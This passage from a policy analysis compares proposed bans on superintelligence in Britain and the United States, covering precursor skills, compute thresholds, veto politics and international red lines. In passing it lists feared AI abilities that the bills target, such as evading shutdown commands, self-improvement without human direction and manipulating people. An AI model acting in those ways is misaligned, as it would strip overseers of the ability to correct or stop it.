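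The draft also regulates what it calls precursors, because nobody can inspect a system that does not exist yet. It lists four skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. Anyone who intentionally works to materially improve such a skill would count as facilitating the development of superintelligence and could go to prison for life. Automating AI research would also be a crime. Some laboratories already do these things, so a ban on superintelligence would immediately restrict work on existing AI.

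The draft applies two standards of proof. Before ministers prescribe precautions for developers, they must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that identifies the threat, explains how each precaution would reduce it, and gives evidence or reasoning that the rules go no further than the threat requires. Ministers must review the assessment at least every six months. The assessment requirement resembles Steel's principle of proportionality, which calls for the least burdensome precaution that works.

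The ban on superintelligence itself requires no such assessment. A developer could not argue in court that the work was meant to produce benefits. ControlAI has in effect decided that the forgone benefits of a superintelligence (B in the cost-benefit rule) can never outweigh the danger. People who share that judgement will find the rule obvious, but the draft includes no way for others to test it.

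The bill had little chance of becoming law, as bills from individual MPs rarely do (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the day the bill was introduced that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures for national security. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's next stage, a debate on its principles, was due on 13 November.

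Five days after that date, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced that a Welsh MP would lead the first House of Commons debate on the subject. If this was the first, MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on the 13th.

### The American superintelligence bill

Bernie Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The Standard reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. The summary Sanders and Casar had published earlier was broader and also covered systems that match human performance. Like the British draft, the bill covers abilities that AI already has. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) lists evading shutdown commands, hacking without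 authorisation, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and self-improvement among the features it would prohibit.

The bill would also pause work on any model trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore apply to models that millions of people have used for years without a catastrophe. Companies could keep offering models already on the market but could not modify them.

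In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders gives both documented incidents and anticipated harm as grounds for a ban. It cites the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it takes the use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could help make weapons that kill tens of millions.

Sanders and Casar also present their bill as a way to hold AI companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI had said that they would stop developing a system if they could not make it safe, and Anthropic had once made a similar commitment. A company can hardly call it unreasonable to stop under conditions where it had promised to. But the companies promised to stop only if a system was dangerous and lacked safeguards, while the proposed ban on superintelligence is permanent. The sponsors' claim that none of the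 companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises is too sweeping, since OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August.

Neither version had become law by the start of December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. The sponsors' prospects improved in November, when the Democrats won control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

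President Trump can veto any AI ban Congress passes. As Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, an override would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin expects winning those votes to be very hard at the present level of concern, and thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports have better prospects.

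The administration's objections are more about innovation and competition with other countries than about the quality of the evidence. Vice President J.D. Vance struck a different tone when, according to Miotti, he told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But he was asking companies to restrain themselves and did not commit the government to banning anything.

### The deadline for red lines

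The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. They had not done so by 1 December, when Burnham was still calling for an international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He hopes to reach one, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

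Burnham's proposals are also milder than red lines, since he has not named a use or capability that every country should forbid. He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check their work, and governments to keep bad actors from getting AI. His principle that humans must always retain control could become a prohibition only if governments agree on what counts as losing control and what happens to a developer who allows it.

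After talking to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, the prime minister warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He accepted this anticipated harm as a reason for urgent action but still rejected a ban.

### What decided the outcomes

Four of the cases above suggest that the drawbacks of a ban matter more to lawmakers than the number of documented victims. If lawmakers followed the record of victims alone, they would ban the uses with the most victims first.

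| | Little to give up | Much to give up |
|---|---|---|
| **Many recorded victims** | Nudify services: banned by the EU | Police searches of stored face images: allowed by the EU under conditions |
| **Few or none** | Social scoring: banned by the EU | Superintelligence: no ban in Britain or the United States |

The outcome in each column is the same whether or not there were victims. Hardly anyone in Europe wanted to defend social scoring or nudify services, but police forces value searches of stored images, and governments hope that advanced AI will bring economic growth and military advantage.

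Four selected cases can only suggest a pattern, and the face-search example relies mostly on arrests in the United States, which European legislators may have considered less relevant. A legislature that weighed everything correctly might also have produced the same table, because under the cost-benefit rule a ban with small drawbacks needs less evidence than one with large drawbacks.

Political difficulty is a separate matter, because it depends on who would bear the cost of a ban and whether they can block it. Some of the European distinctions are hard to explain by evidence or by total cost. For example, European law bans emotion recognition on office workers but not on shoppers, although it is equally unreliable for both. California's legislature passed a bill forbidding the release of dangerous models before any model had hurt anyone, but the governor vetoed it. Four in five Americans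 want AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin, so public opposition is not the main obstacle to federal rules. A president who opposes such rules can veto them, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto.
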